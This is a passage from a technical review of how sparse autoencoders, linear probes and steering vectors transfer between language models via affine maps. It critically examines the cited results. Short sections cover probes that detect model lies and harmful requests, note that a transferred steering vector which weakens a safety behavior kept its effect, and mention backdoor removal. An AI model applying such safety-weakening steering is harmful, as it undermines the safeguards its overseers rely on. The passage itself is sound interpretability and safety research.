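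Ognev and colleagues also attached new models to the finished dictionary, and this gives a direct comparison with a linear map. One method trains a new encoder and decoder for the new model and leaves everything else fixed. The other maps the new model's vectors linearly into the space of a model that is already attached, much as Chen and colleagues do in the first step of their transfer. The figures are the explained variance as a share of what the new model's own SAE achieves:

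| New model | New encoder and decoder | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 98% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 97% | 67% |

For Gemma-3-1B, the linear map explains about 57% of the variance, almost the same as the 58% that Chen and colleagues' transferred SAE explains in Gemma-2-9B. The models and methods differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but in both studies a linear map alone leaves much of the variance unexplained. Training on the new model's own vectors recovers most of what the map misses.

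That training takes about as much compute as training an ordinary SAE. The shared dictionary for four models has 478 million parameters, the same as four separate SAEs, so it saves no memory either. It does save work in describing features. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, and researchers usually have another language model write a description of each. With a shared dictionary, they need to do this only once. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) aims for the same saving with separate SAEs. It trains adapters that map the decoder directions of smaller models into another model's space, where a single trained explainer can describe them.

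## Which features survive the move?

A transferred SAE's overall scores don't show the large differences between its features. When Chen and colleagues scored features individually, most did much better than a random baseline, but some didn't transfer and a few seemed to reverse their effect. Features that track sentence structure transferred more consistently than those that track meaning.

### Scoring a single feature

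Comparing features across two SAEs usually starts with matching the features in one to those in the other. A transferred SAE avoids this step, because its 500th feature is the original's 500th feature with its directions mapped. But we still need to check whether the two features do the same thing in their own models.

One can compare a transferred feature with the original by checking whether both activate on the same tokens and push the prediction toward the same next tokens. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix gives its logit weights, one number per vocabulary entry, which show how much the feature directly raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

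Bricken and colleagues found that logit weights can be misleading on their own. They compared features from two one-layer Transformers trained from different random initializations. One pair of features fired on "pone", a journal abbreviation in citations, and predicted the full stop that follows it. The two features' activations correlated at 0.98, but their logit weights correlated negatively. Only the full stop had a large weight in both models, and the weights for all other tokens were close to noise.

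They therefore multiplied the feature's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next. Chen and colleagues compute this attribution score for the original feature in the smaller model and for the transferred feature in the larger one, over the same text. The Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores is the attribution correlation:

corr( *f*(*t*) · *v*(*t*+1), *f*′(*t*) · *v*′(*t*+1) )

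Here *f*(*t*) is the feature's activation at token *t*, *v*(*t*+1) is its logit weight for the next token, and the primes mark the transferred feature.

For example, suppose a feature fires on the last comma of a list, as in "I bought apples, bananas, and pears", where the next token is " and". If the feature has an activation of 4 and a logit weight of 0.5 for " and", its score at the comma is 2. Over four positions, two of which are such commas, the original feature might score 0, 2, 0, 2 and the transferred feature 0, 1, 0, 1. The attribution correlation is 1, even though the transferred feature is half as strong. If the mapped direction lowered the score of " and" instead, the transferred feature's scores would be 0, −1, 0, −1 and the correlation would be −1. The features that Chen and colleagues describe as flipped would show this pattern.

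The measure has two weaknesses. It ignores scale, so a feature that arrives at a tenth of its strength can still score 1. It also counts only the feature's direct effect on the output. That is reasonable in a one-layer model, where only the normalization and the unembedding come afterward. In GPT-2 medium, fourteen layers run after the stitch, and if a feature mainly supplies information to those layers, its direct effect may reflect little of what it does.

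### Separating structure from meaning

To sort features into two groups, Chen and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Draw a sentence from a large collection of text.
2. Ask a language model (the chat version of Gemma-2-9B) to rewrite it five times, keeping the punctuation, grammar and function words such as "the" and "and", but replacing the content words with unrelated ones.
3. Run all six versions through the smaller model and record which SAE features activate anywhere in each version.
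4. Count a feature as structural if it activates in every version, and as semantic otherwise.

"I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might be rewritten as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". The last-comma feature fires in both sentences, so it is structural, while a food feature fires only in the first, so it is semantic. This classification uses only the original SAE, so the quality of the stitch can't affect it.

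Chen and colleagues give these examples from Pythia-70m:

| Group | Feature | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Geometric concepts | "any vertex of a triangle" |
| Semantic | Words ending in "-bility" | "brand awareness and desirability" |
| Structural | Nouns after "the" | "the plot beats" |
| Structural | Token after "and" in a list | "Java, PHP, Python and Ruby" |

The "-bility" feature responds to spelling more than to meaning. It is in the semantic group because the rewrites replace the words that contain the ending, so "semantic" here means "sensitive to the choice of content words".

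The rewrites are also noisy, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In one set, all six versions begin with "But", so a feature that fires only on "But" wrongly counts as structural. In the same set, a feature for possessives would fail the test and wrongly count as semantic, because the original ("Arizona's system") and four of the rewrites have a possessive but one rewrite doesn't. Another set starts from an advertisement for a promo code, and all five rewrites mention a discount code, an offer code or a coupon, so a feature for special offers could pass as structural.

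Another problem is that very frequent features tend to end up in the structural group regardless of what they represent. Suppose a feature fires on one token in five, whatever the text is about. Given six versions of a 20-token sentence, it would fire at least once in every version about 93% of the time. A feature that fires on one token in fifty would do so about 0.1% of the time.

### What transfers

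Chen and colleagues plotted the attribution correlations of structural and semantic features for the stitch from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, leaving out dead features. Structural features transferred more consistently. Semantic features dominated both the highest and the lowest scores, so they tended to transfer either well or badly.

Chen and colleagues describe the plots for Pythia and Gemma as "somewhat similar". In all three pairs, they report that structural features transfer well and that a cluster of semantic features doesn't transfer. They don't claim that the semantic features at the top of the GPT-2 plot recur in the other pairs. They present these results as plots without a summary statistic, so it's hard to say how large the difference is in any of the pairs.

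They think the result supports the view that core language features, which are mostly structural, stay similar across model sizes, while a larger model uses its extra width mainly to represent more meanings and more specific ones. The experiment can test this only indirectly, because it starts from features of the smaller model and so can't detect features that only the larger model has. If a semantic feature fails to transfer, the larger model may have split it into several finer ones, which would fit their view, or the stitch may convert it badly.

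Structural features might transfer better because they are common and the stitch's fit favors common features. Chen and colleagues point out that structural features tend to fire more often, and that fitting by squared error favors directions with high variance. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens adds a hundred times as much to the total squared error as an equally strong one that fires on 0.01%, so converting it accurately reduces the error much more. A rare structural feature might therefore transfer as badly as a rare semantic one.

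Rarity could also produce some of the polarization by itself. Suppose a feature fires only once in the test text. If the transferred feature fires at that token and nowhere else, the correlation is 1 (or −1 if the effect reverses). If it fires only at some other token, the correlation is about 0. A feature that fires thousands of times can transfer partially, so its correlation can fall anywhere in between. Comparing structural and semantic features that fire equally often would distinguish these explanations, but Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison.

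The polarization agrees with a separate result, in which directions that make Gemma answer in a given language transfer well for some languages and badly for others.

### Entropy features and attention features

Some features have a function inside the model that their logit weights barely reflect. Chen and colleagues looked for two kinds of these features in GPT-2 small, both resembling neurons that recur in separately trained models, and checked whether they kept the same function after transfer to GPT-2 medium.

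Entropy features adjust how confident the model is without favoring any particular token. They write large vectors in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so they hardly change the scores directly. But the final normalization divides the residual stream by roughly its length, so a longer vector shrinks all the scores together. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the model gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Halving the scores to 1 and 0 gives 0.73 and 0.27.

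Chen and colleagues defined the ignored directions as those with the smallest 2% of the unembedding's singular values. GPT-2 medium has about 20 of these out of 1,024 directions, and a random vector would have only about 2% of its squared length there. Two entropy features that they found in the SAE for GPT-2 small still had large activations after the transfer, and still wrote heavily into the ignored directions of GPT-2 medium's own unembedding. This is unlikely to be luck, because the stitch's training objective involves neither model's unembedding. But the result only tests the features' geometry, and a direct test of their role would change the transferred features and measure whether GPT-2 medium becomes more or less confident.

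The second kind, attention deactivation features, switches off attention heads. A layer's attention part has several heads, each of which divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens. When a head isn't useful, it often puts nearly all of its weight on the first token, and then it has little effect on the output. A deactivation feature pushes a head into this state.

To find a feature that helps switch off an attention head, Chen and colleagues borrowed two techniques from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. The first scores every pair of a feature and a later attention head with a heuristic, to find likely candidates. The second removes the feature's contribution to one head's input at the current token and leaves everything else unchanged. If the head then puts less weight on the first token, the feature was helping to switch the head off.

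One feature in GPT-2 small passed, and after the transfer it also reduced the activity of a head in GPT-2 medium. But it had the opposite effect on another head there, which became less active when the feature was removed. Chen and colleagues call this somewhat mysterious. It is less surprising given that GPT-2 medium has 224 attention heads after the joint, each of which reads the residual stream through its own matrices, so a map that places a direction correctly for one head doesn't control how the others respond to it.

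The number of heads also weakens the positive result. Chen and colleagues report that they could still find a head that the feature deactivates, but a search over 224 heads might find one for many directions that have nothing to do with attention. Running the same search on random directions of the same length would show how often this happens. The functional evidence consists of three features, moved one way between one pair of models.

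### Would a retrained SAE have the same features?

All of these results describe the features of particular SAEs, and a second SAE trained on the same model can have quite different ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160m. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the random starting weights.

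Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia-160m, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

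Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An explanation of this feature predicted its activations well, but its closest match in the other SAE activated on something unrelated. TopK SAEs, the type that Chen and colleagues used for GPT-2 and Pythia, were less stable than SAEs that use ReLU, an older activation function, and a penalty on the size of feature values.

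More training data makes an SAE's features more stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of SAEs trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matching features rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction quality was already close to that of the full run, so an SAE can reconstruct a model's vectors well while its features are still changing.

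Data alone can't guarantee that SAEs agree, however. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data learn the same features if, among other conditions, training gets close to the best possible solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement to training that falls short of the best solution, because the SAE loss has many local optima where training can stop.

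Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found signs that the second condition fails too. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on the residual stream of GPT-2, each from a different random start, and counted how often a feature from one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%, higher than in Paulo and Belrose's tests, which used other models, larger SAEs and a stricter definition of a match. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between:

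| | Stable features (in at least 95% of SAEs) | Unstable features (in at most 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that activate the feature | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Explanations that contain the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Explanations that contain the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Effective number of dimensions, relative to the model's width | 0.80–0.81 | 0.59–0.65 |

Unstable features mostly respond to rare surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them changed the next-token loss much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

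The last row shows that the unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions, which are nearly the same in every SAE. SAEs can learn different features within the same dimensions, as the example of a plane shows. Feature values can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in a plane. One SAE might use directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another might use 60, 180 and 300. Both sets reach every point, but each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features count as shared.

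This ambiguity affects how far the results generalize, because retraining the SAE for GPT-2 small would change which features are available to score. It doesn't distort any given feature's attribution correlation, because the transferred feature comes from the stitch and not from a second SAE. A claim about whole spaces is safer than a claim about single features, because an affine map converts the entire plane whichever three directions an SAE uses. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across* (2024) supports the claim about spaces. It pairs SAE features from different language models by how their activations correlate, compares the spatial relations among the paired features, and finds high similarity.

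Instability may also explain why some of the semantic features transferred badly. A feature for a word fragment usually stops firing when a rewrite replaces the word, so Chen and colleagues' procedure would count it as semantic, as it did with "-bility". Such features also fire rarely, so training puts little pressure on the stitch to convert them accurately. Some of the features that transferred badly may therefore represent fragments that another SAE for the same model wouldn't contain, rather than concepts that the larger model represents differently. Scoring the features of several SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained from different random starts, would show whether stable semantic features transfer better than unstable ones.

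## Do probes work on another model?

A probe trained on one model can usually detect the same property in another, with some loss of accuracy, and converting it takes no labeled examples from the second model. This works between models of one family and, in the few tests so far, between families. It works less well on text that the affine map was not fitted on.

### The conversion rule

Let *w* be the weights of a probe trained on the small model, written as a column, and *t* its threshold. The probe outputs yes for a vector *x* if the weighted sum *xw* is greater than *t*.

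To use this probe on the large model's vector *h*, one maps *h* down first:

(*hP*↓ + *b*↓)*w* > *t*

Moving the constant part to the right-hand side gives

*h*(*P*↓*w*) > *t* − *b*↓*w*

This is also a probe, but it applies directly to the large model's vectors, with weights *P*↓*w* and threshold *t* − *b*↓*w*. Its weights use the downward matrix even though the probe is transferred from the small model to the large one, as do the encoder weights of a transferred sparse autoencoder (SAE).

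For example, suppose the small model has width two and the large one width three. The probe's weights are (2, −1) and its threshold is 3. The downward matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its offset is (1, 0). The new weights are (2, −1, 1) and the new threshold is 3 − 2 = 1.

The map turns the large model's vector (1, 0, 0) into (2, 0), which the original probe scores as 4, one above its threshold of 3. The new probe scores the large model's vector directly as 2, which is also one above its own threshold of 1. With the old threshold, the new weights would have given the wrong answer.

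The new probe has the same rank limit as a transferred SAE. In the example, adding (1, 1, −1) to the large model's vector changes neither the mapped vector nor the score.

### From Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on eight datasets from SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs. Each dataset poses a yes-or-no question about a text. They used dense probes, which read the whole vector, and sparse probes, which read only a few SAE features. The sparse probes worked as follows:

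1. Run labeled texts through Pythia-70m and its SAE, and average each feature's value over the tokens.
2. Keep the *k* features whose average is highest in the "yes" texts relative to the "no" texts, with *k* between 1 and 50.
3. Train a probe on those *k* values.
4. Transfer the SAE to Pythia-160m, compute the same *k* features there and apply the probe.

In the last step, the Pythia-70m probe was either reused unchanged or retrained on the transferred features. Both versions were compared with probes on random features and with probes on features from an SAE trained on Pythia-160m.

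The reused probes beat random features on most datasets but did badly on the code and language datasets. Probes retrained on the same features did almost as well as probes on the model's own SAE, including on code and language. The GPT-2 pair showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues published the accuracies only as plots, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

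Since retraining helps so much, the transferred features must still contain the information, and the probe's weights or threshold must be wrong. A linear probe on a single feature has one weight and one threshold, so retraining can correct only a shifted scale or a reversed sign. With more features, retraining can also change their relative weights.

A shifted threshold could naturally result from the text used to fit the maps, OpenWebText, which is mostly English prose. If the map misplaces all French text by about the same amount, all the French scores shift together. The probe would still rank French texts correctly against one another, but the old cutoff would be in the wrong place. Measuring how well the reused probes rank texts, as well as their accuracy, would test this explanation.

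Averaged over the datasets, a dense probe trained on Pythia-70m's whole vectors and applied without retraining to Pythia-160m's mapped-down vectors was about as accurate as one trained on Pythia-160m. The dimensions that the downward map discards therefore seem to matter little for these eight tasks. These tasks test fairly simple properties of a text, though, and a property that only the larger model represents would be a harder test.

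### When is a transferred probe worth having?

Once they had fitted the map, which takes no labels, Chen and colleagues needed no further vectors from Pythia-160m to build the probe.

Probe labels usually describe the text, not the model, so a researcher who still has the labeled texts can run them through the second model and train a new probe. This takes far less compute than fitting an affine map on 92 million token positions. Transferring a probe is useful when the labeled texts are private or lost, or when there are many probes to move, since the same map works for all of them.

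Transferring a probe also helps when the labels depend on the model. To get labels for a probe that detects questions a model can't answer, Sadeghi and Becker had each model answer each of 4,000 factual questions six times. With a transferred probe, the second model needs this step only to check the result.

### Between model families

Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, in all six directions. They fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text and took one vector per piece, at its last token, so they didn't need to align tokens across the different tokenizers. The probes detected whether an answer to a question was true and whether a review was positive.

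Each probe comes from a formula instead of step-by-step training. The formula takes the difference between the average "yes" vector and the average "no" vector, then gives less weight to directions in which vectors with the same label vary a lot.

The measure is AUROC, the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5, and each model's own probes reached 0.96 to 0.98. The table shows the percentage of the target model's advantage over guessing that a transferred probe kept. "Wrong matrix" means the matrix that is correct for steering vectors, and "rotation" means an orthogonal map.

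| Probe moved | Truthfulness, correct rule | Truthfulness, wrong matrix | Truthfulness, rotation | Sentiment, correct rule | Sentiment, wrong matrix | Sentiment, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 62 | 80 | 89 | 84 | 95 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 10 | 89 | 86 | −10 | 57 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 74 | 83 | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 10 | 90 | 91 | 17 | 76 |
| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 83 | 93 | 91 | 86 | 93 |
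| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 87 | 90 | 91 | 85 | 93 |

With the correct rule, every probe kept 81 to 91%, for an AUROC of roughly 0.87 to 0.94. These percentages overstate how well the probes transferred, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. For example, Qwen's own truthfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.96, and the one transferred from Llama has about 0.87. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the class averages are about 2.5 standard deviations apart for Qwen's probe and 1.6 for Llama's. Measured this way, the transferred probes kept only 65 to 79% of the original separation.

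The wrong matrix did no harm in some pairs but failed badly whenever Gemma was the target. It maps the probe to the direction in which Gemma's vectors would move, and those vectors move a lot in directions unrelated to the property. Even the difference between Gemma's own average vectors for true and false answers barely works as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60. The rotation, which uses the same rule for both kinds of direction, did about as well as the correct affine rule in ten of twelve cases, but clearly worse for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma.

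A probe can work even when the map fits poorly overall. Moving the truthfulness probe from Llama to Qwen uses the map from Qwen to Llama, which explains only 14% of the variance on the truthfulness texts, yet the probe kept 81% of its advantage. A probe reads a single direction, so the map can be wrong about nearly everything else. If the map makes the same error on every text of a certain kind, AUROC also stays the same, because all scores shift equally. For the same reason, these results don't show whether the transferred thresholds would work, and the reused Pythia probes may have failed because of their thresholds.

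The probe for unanswerable questions kept 89 to 96% of the advantage, or 82 to 92% on the stricter scale. This is surprisingly high, given that the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. However, the models declined most of these questions, so the probe mainly separates questions a model will decline from those it will get right. What makes a fact obscure is probably similar for all three models.

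These results come from one layer in each of three models. Sadeghi and Becker also trained and tested the truthfulness probes on separate parts of the same question set, and such probes often generalize poorly to other data.

### Probes for deception

Nyoma (2026), in the single-author preprint *Rift*, moved a probe for lies between three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) without fitting a map. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once under instructions to play a character who gets them wrong. Nyoma also ran 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each vector by its cosine similarities to the vectors for those prompts. These 48 numbers don't change if a model's vectors are rotated, so probes trained on them can be applied to any of the models.

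Probes trained on one model had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.98 on the other two, averaging 0.933. When the second model lied in a bluffing game instead of a role-play, the average fell to 0.821.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the probes still worked between Qwen and SmolLM2 (AUROC 0.87 to 0.90). But the pairs with Phi-3 failed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, which means the probe ranked almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding but leaves the question open. Either way, meaningless filler reversed the result, so the probe responds to the form of the prompt as well as to lying. Both kinds of lie also followed an explicit instruction to say something false, so the experiment gives little evidence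 about lies that a model tells on its own.

Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, got much weaker results between Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained a separate truthfulness probe on the output of every attention head and used its accuracy as the head's score. Without alignment, the two models' head scores had a correlation of only 0.10. After they rotated Vicuna's probe weights to match Mistral's and scored them on Mistral, the correlation with Mistral's own scores rose to 0.31.

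This is a poor test of a stitch. Choi and colleagues fitted the rotation on the probe weights rather than on the models' vectors, and they paired heads by layer and position. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no particular reason for the fifth head of one model to match the fifth head of another. The method also needs trained probes for both models, which removes the main benefit of transfer.

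### When no map is needed

Like SAEs, probes often work unchanged on fine-tuned versions of the same model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained truthfulness probes on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied them to its instruction-tuned version:

| Test statements | Probe from the base model, % correct | Instruction-tuned model's own probe, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 95.8 | 95.9 |
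| Spanish-English translations | 88.8 | 84.1 |
| Inventors | 90.2 | 87.9 |
| Classes of animals | 98.9 | 99.1 |

On two of the four sets the borrowed probe was better, so a model's own probe isn't always the upper limit.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families. He then applied them to an instruction-tuned version of each model and to a version that DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's reasoning. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUROC was only between −0.011 and +0.027.

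A turn of that size doesn't necessarily make the old probe less accurate. Suppose that the averages for harmful and harmless prompts lie 10 units apart along the old direction, and that further training adds a gap of 5 units along a perpendicular one. The line between the averages turns by 27 degrees, but they are still 10 units apart along the old direction.

Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that sees only the text of the prompt. His training set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as killing a person and killing a Python process. On this set, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On a second collection of prompts, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

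The same check would be useful for probes transferred through a stitch. A probe that relies on certain words would still transfer through a map that preserved little more than token identity, so its success would be weak evidence that the two models represent harm or truth in the same way.

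## Do steering vectors work on another model?

A steering vector built on one model often changes another model's behavior in the intended way, but usually by less than a vector built directly on the second model. The loss varies a lot with the behavior. Between two Gemma-2 models, a transferred vector for answering in German worked as well as the receiving model's own vector, while the one for Hungarian hardly worked.

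### The conversion rule

Chen and colleagues move a steering vector in three steps:

1. Multiply the vector *v* by the matrix of the map into the new model, which gives *vP*. Leave out the offset *b*.
2. Rescale the result to length one.
3. Set the strength again, using the new model's internal vectors.

The offset drops out because a steering vector is usually a difference between two averages. Let *f* be the small model's average vector over French text and *e* its average over English text. Mapping both averages and subtracting gives

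(*fP* + *b*) − (*eP* + *b*) = (*f* − *e*)*P*

For example, suppose *f* is (4, 1) and *e* is (1, 1), so the steering vector is (3, 0). The matrix *P* has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0), and the offset is (0, 5, 0). The map sends *f* to (4, 7, 4) and *e* to (1, 7, 1). Their difference is (3, 0, 3), which equals (3, 0)*P*.

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) adds the offset anyway. In the example, this turns the steering vector into (3, 5, 3), which pushes hardest along the second coordinate, where French and English don't differ. The opposite vector, (−3, 0), becomes (−3, 5, −3), so steering toward French and steering away from it both raise the second coordinate by 5. The paper's transferred vectors still worked, so the offset may have been small compared with the mapped vectors.

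### Setting the strength again

To fix the component along *v*, Chen and colleagues replace the vector *h* at each token with

*h* + (*z* − *h*·*v*)*v*

where *z* is the average component along *v* over text in the target language. If *z* is 10 and the current component is 2, this adds 8 times *v*.

The value of *z* can't be reused in another model, because vector lengths differ greatly between models. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker used, a typical residual stream vector has a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. They therefore scaled the steering vector to a fixed fraction of the residual stream vector's length, but even that didn't make the models comparable. At one tenth, steering changed Gemma's predictions on unrelated text about 100 times as much as they wanted, so they used one hundredth for Gemma.

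Measuring *z* in the new model requires running text in the target language through it. A researcher with that text and some English text could build the new model's own steering vector almost as easily. Transfer therefore saves little work in this case, and the experiment is more useful as a test of the map.

### Switching the response language

Chen and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B answer English prompts in 20 other languages. They computed the steering vectors from EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings with translations. The 163 test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether models follow instructions. They removed those instructions, so no prompt asked for a particular language. A language detector then classified each response.

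Without steering, at most 1% of responses were in the target language. The table gives the percentage with steering for eleven of the languages and the average over all 20, calculated from the published figures:

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
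| Italian | 69 | 60 | 7 | 56 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Polish | 62 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Romanian | 40 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

With 163 prompts, the 95% interval around a figure near 80% extends roughly seven points in each direction, so the German results don't differ meaningfully. The failures in Hungarian and Latvian are far too large to be chance. Gemma-2-2B's own vectors can push it into both languages, but the vectors from the larger model have almost no effect.

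Upward transfer loses 10 points on average and downward transfer loses 25, but the gap is mostly because Gemma-2-9B's own vectors fail in many languages. In nine languages, these vectors reach at most 9%, while the smaller model's own vectors reach between 23% and 83%. The nine are consecutive when sorted by language code, from French to Romanian, which suggests an error in one batch of runs more than a property of the model. Chen and colleagues offer no explanation.

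Gemma-2-9B can respond in French when steered with the transferred vector, so the failure of its own French vector must come from the vector itself or the strength chosen for it. In the other eleven languages, the larger model's own vectors average 54% and the transferred ones 18%. This gap is a better estimate of the loss from upward transfer, and it is much larger than the overall average suggests.

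### What the clipped ratio hides

Chen and colleagues summarized the results by dividing the transferred vector's percentage by that of the model's own vector. They clipped the ratio to between 0 and 1 and counted 0/0 as 0. Most ratios were near 0 or 1, and they concluded that transfer works well for some languages and poorly for others.

That is true of the downward results, but clipping distorts the upward ones:

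- German gets 0.98, because 83% is almost as good as 85%.
- French gets 1, although 69/9 is nearly 8. A transferred vector that does far better than the model's own looks the same as one that matches it.
- Romanian also gets 1. One response in 163 was in Romanian with the transferred vector and none with the model's own, so the ratio is infinite before clipping.
- Latvian gets 0, although the model's own vector did no better.

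In the upward direction, six languages have a clipped ratio of exactly 1, but the model's own vector reaches less than 10% in all six. German and Spanish are the only languages where the ratio is high because the model's own vector worked and the transferred vector did nearly as well. Reporting both vectors' percentages side by side avoids this problem.

The downward ratios are more reliable because Gemma-2-2B's own vectors worked at least moderately in every language. German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese all keep more than 80% of the effect. Eight languages, including Czech, Hungarian and Latvian, keep less than 10%.

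### Common and rare languages

Chen and colleagues estimated how common each language is by classifying the sentences in 100,000 samples of OpenWebText. More common languages had higher clipped ratios. As with rare features, training the map by direct matching does little to make it convert rare languages accurately.

However, the two models may also represent rare languages less similarly, because they saw less text in those languages during training. A language's rarity in OpenWebText doesn't separate these explanations, since languages that are rare there are probably rare in Gemma's training data too. Refitting the map with more Hungarian and Latvian text would help separate them. If the transferred vectors improved, the cause was too little text in those languages when the map was first fitted.

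Frequency also can't explain why the Greek vector reaches 48% when transferred to the smaller model but 4% when transferred to the larger. One possible cause is the rank limit, since the direction that produces Greek may lie mostly outside the part of Gemma-2-9B's space that the upward map can reach. To test this, one could map the larger model's own Greek vector down and back up, then steer with the result.

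Steering toward formatting instructions in the chat versions of the two models gave weaker results than the language test.

### Other behaviors in the same Gemma pair

Bello and colleagues also moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. They fitted an affine map between layers at a similar relative depth, using ten million tokens of the Pile for the base models and a mixture of the Pile and chat conversations for the chat models. They made most of their steering vectors by averaging the last-token vectors for each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. They added the mapped vector at every token position.

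Bello and colleagues steered the larger model with three SAE features, for dogs, capital letters and French. In one demonstration, the model continued a sentence about a new religion, and with the steering vector for mentions of dogs, the continuation turned to dog-catchers and fleas. Mapping the SAE's feature values directly into the larger model's vectors steered better than mapping the residual stream.

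They also report that a vector which weakens a safety behavior kept its effect when they transferred it.

In a broader test, Bello and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B on a collection of multiple-choice tasks, once with its own vector and once with the transferred one. They scored each question as the logit of the answer that shows a given behavior minus the logit of the other answer, then compared the two sets of scores at each steering strength. In most tasks the correlation was high and the mean squared error low. They present the results as plots, so it is hard to give a typical value.

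High correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both sets of scores come from the same model answering the same questions. At strength zero, the two sets are identical and the correlation is exactly 1. Suppose that three questions have scores of −4, 0 and 4 without steering, that the model's own vector raises each score by 1, and that the transferred vector does nothing. The scores are then −3, 1 and 5 with the model's own vector and −4, 0 and 4 with the transferred one, and the correlation is still 1. The mean squared error is 1, which looks small beside the differences between questions. Comparing the average change in score under each vector would show how much of the steering effect transfers.

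Bello and colleagues also tried to show that the two models' features are linearly related. They paired 16,384 SAE decoder directions from each model by feature number and fitted a linear map from the larger model's directions to the smaller model's. The square root of the total squared error was about 114. If each direction has length one, as is usual for SAEs, predicting zero everywhere would give 128, so the map leaves (114/128)², or about 79%, of the squared length unexplained.

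Two unrelated sets of directions would give about the same result, because a fit with 3,584 inputs and 16,384 examples explains about 22% of the variance by chance and leaves 78% unexplained. This isn't surprising, since nothing makes separately trained SAEs give the same feature the same number. Bello and colleagues found much larger errors for random matrices, but the random entries could simply have been larger. The steering results don't depend on this argument.

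Bello and colleagues contrast their method with concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), whose applications include removing backdoors (planted triggers that switch a model to unwanted behavior). According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, fitted it on the same data that produced the steering vectors, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. That data contains exactly the difference the map has to convert, but fitting on such a narrow set makes overfitting easier. It is therefore unclear whether the affine maps did poorly because the models were not linearly related or because the data were insufficient.

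### A map fitted on the vocabulary

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fit a map from the models' weights alone, without running any text. Their method, Emb2Emb, works as follows:

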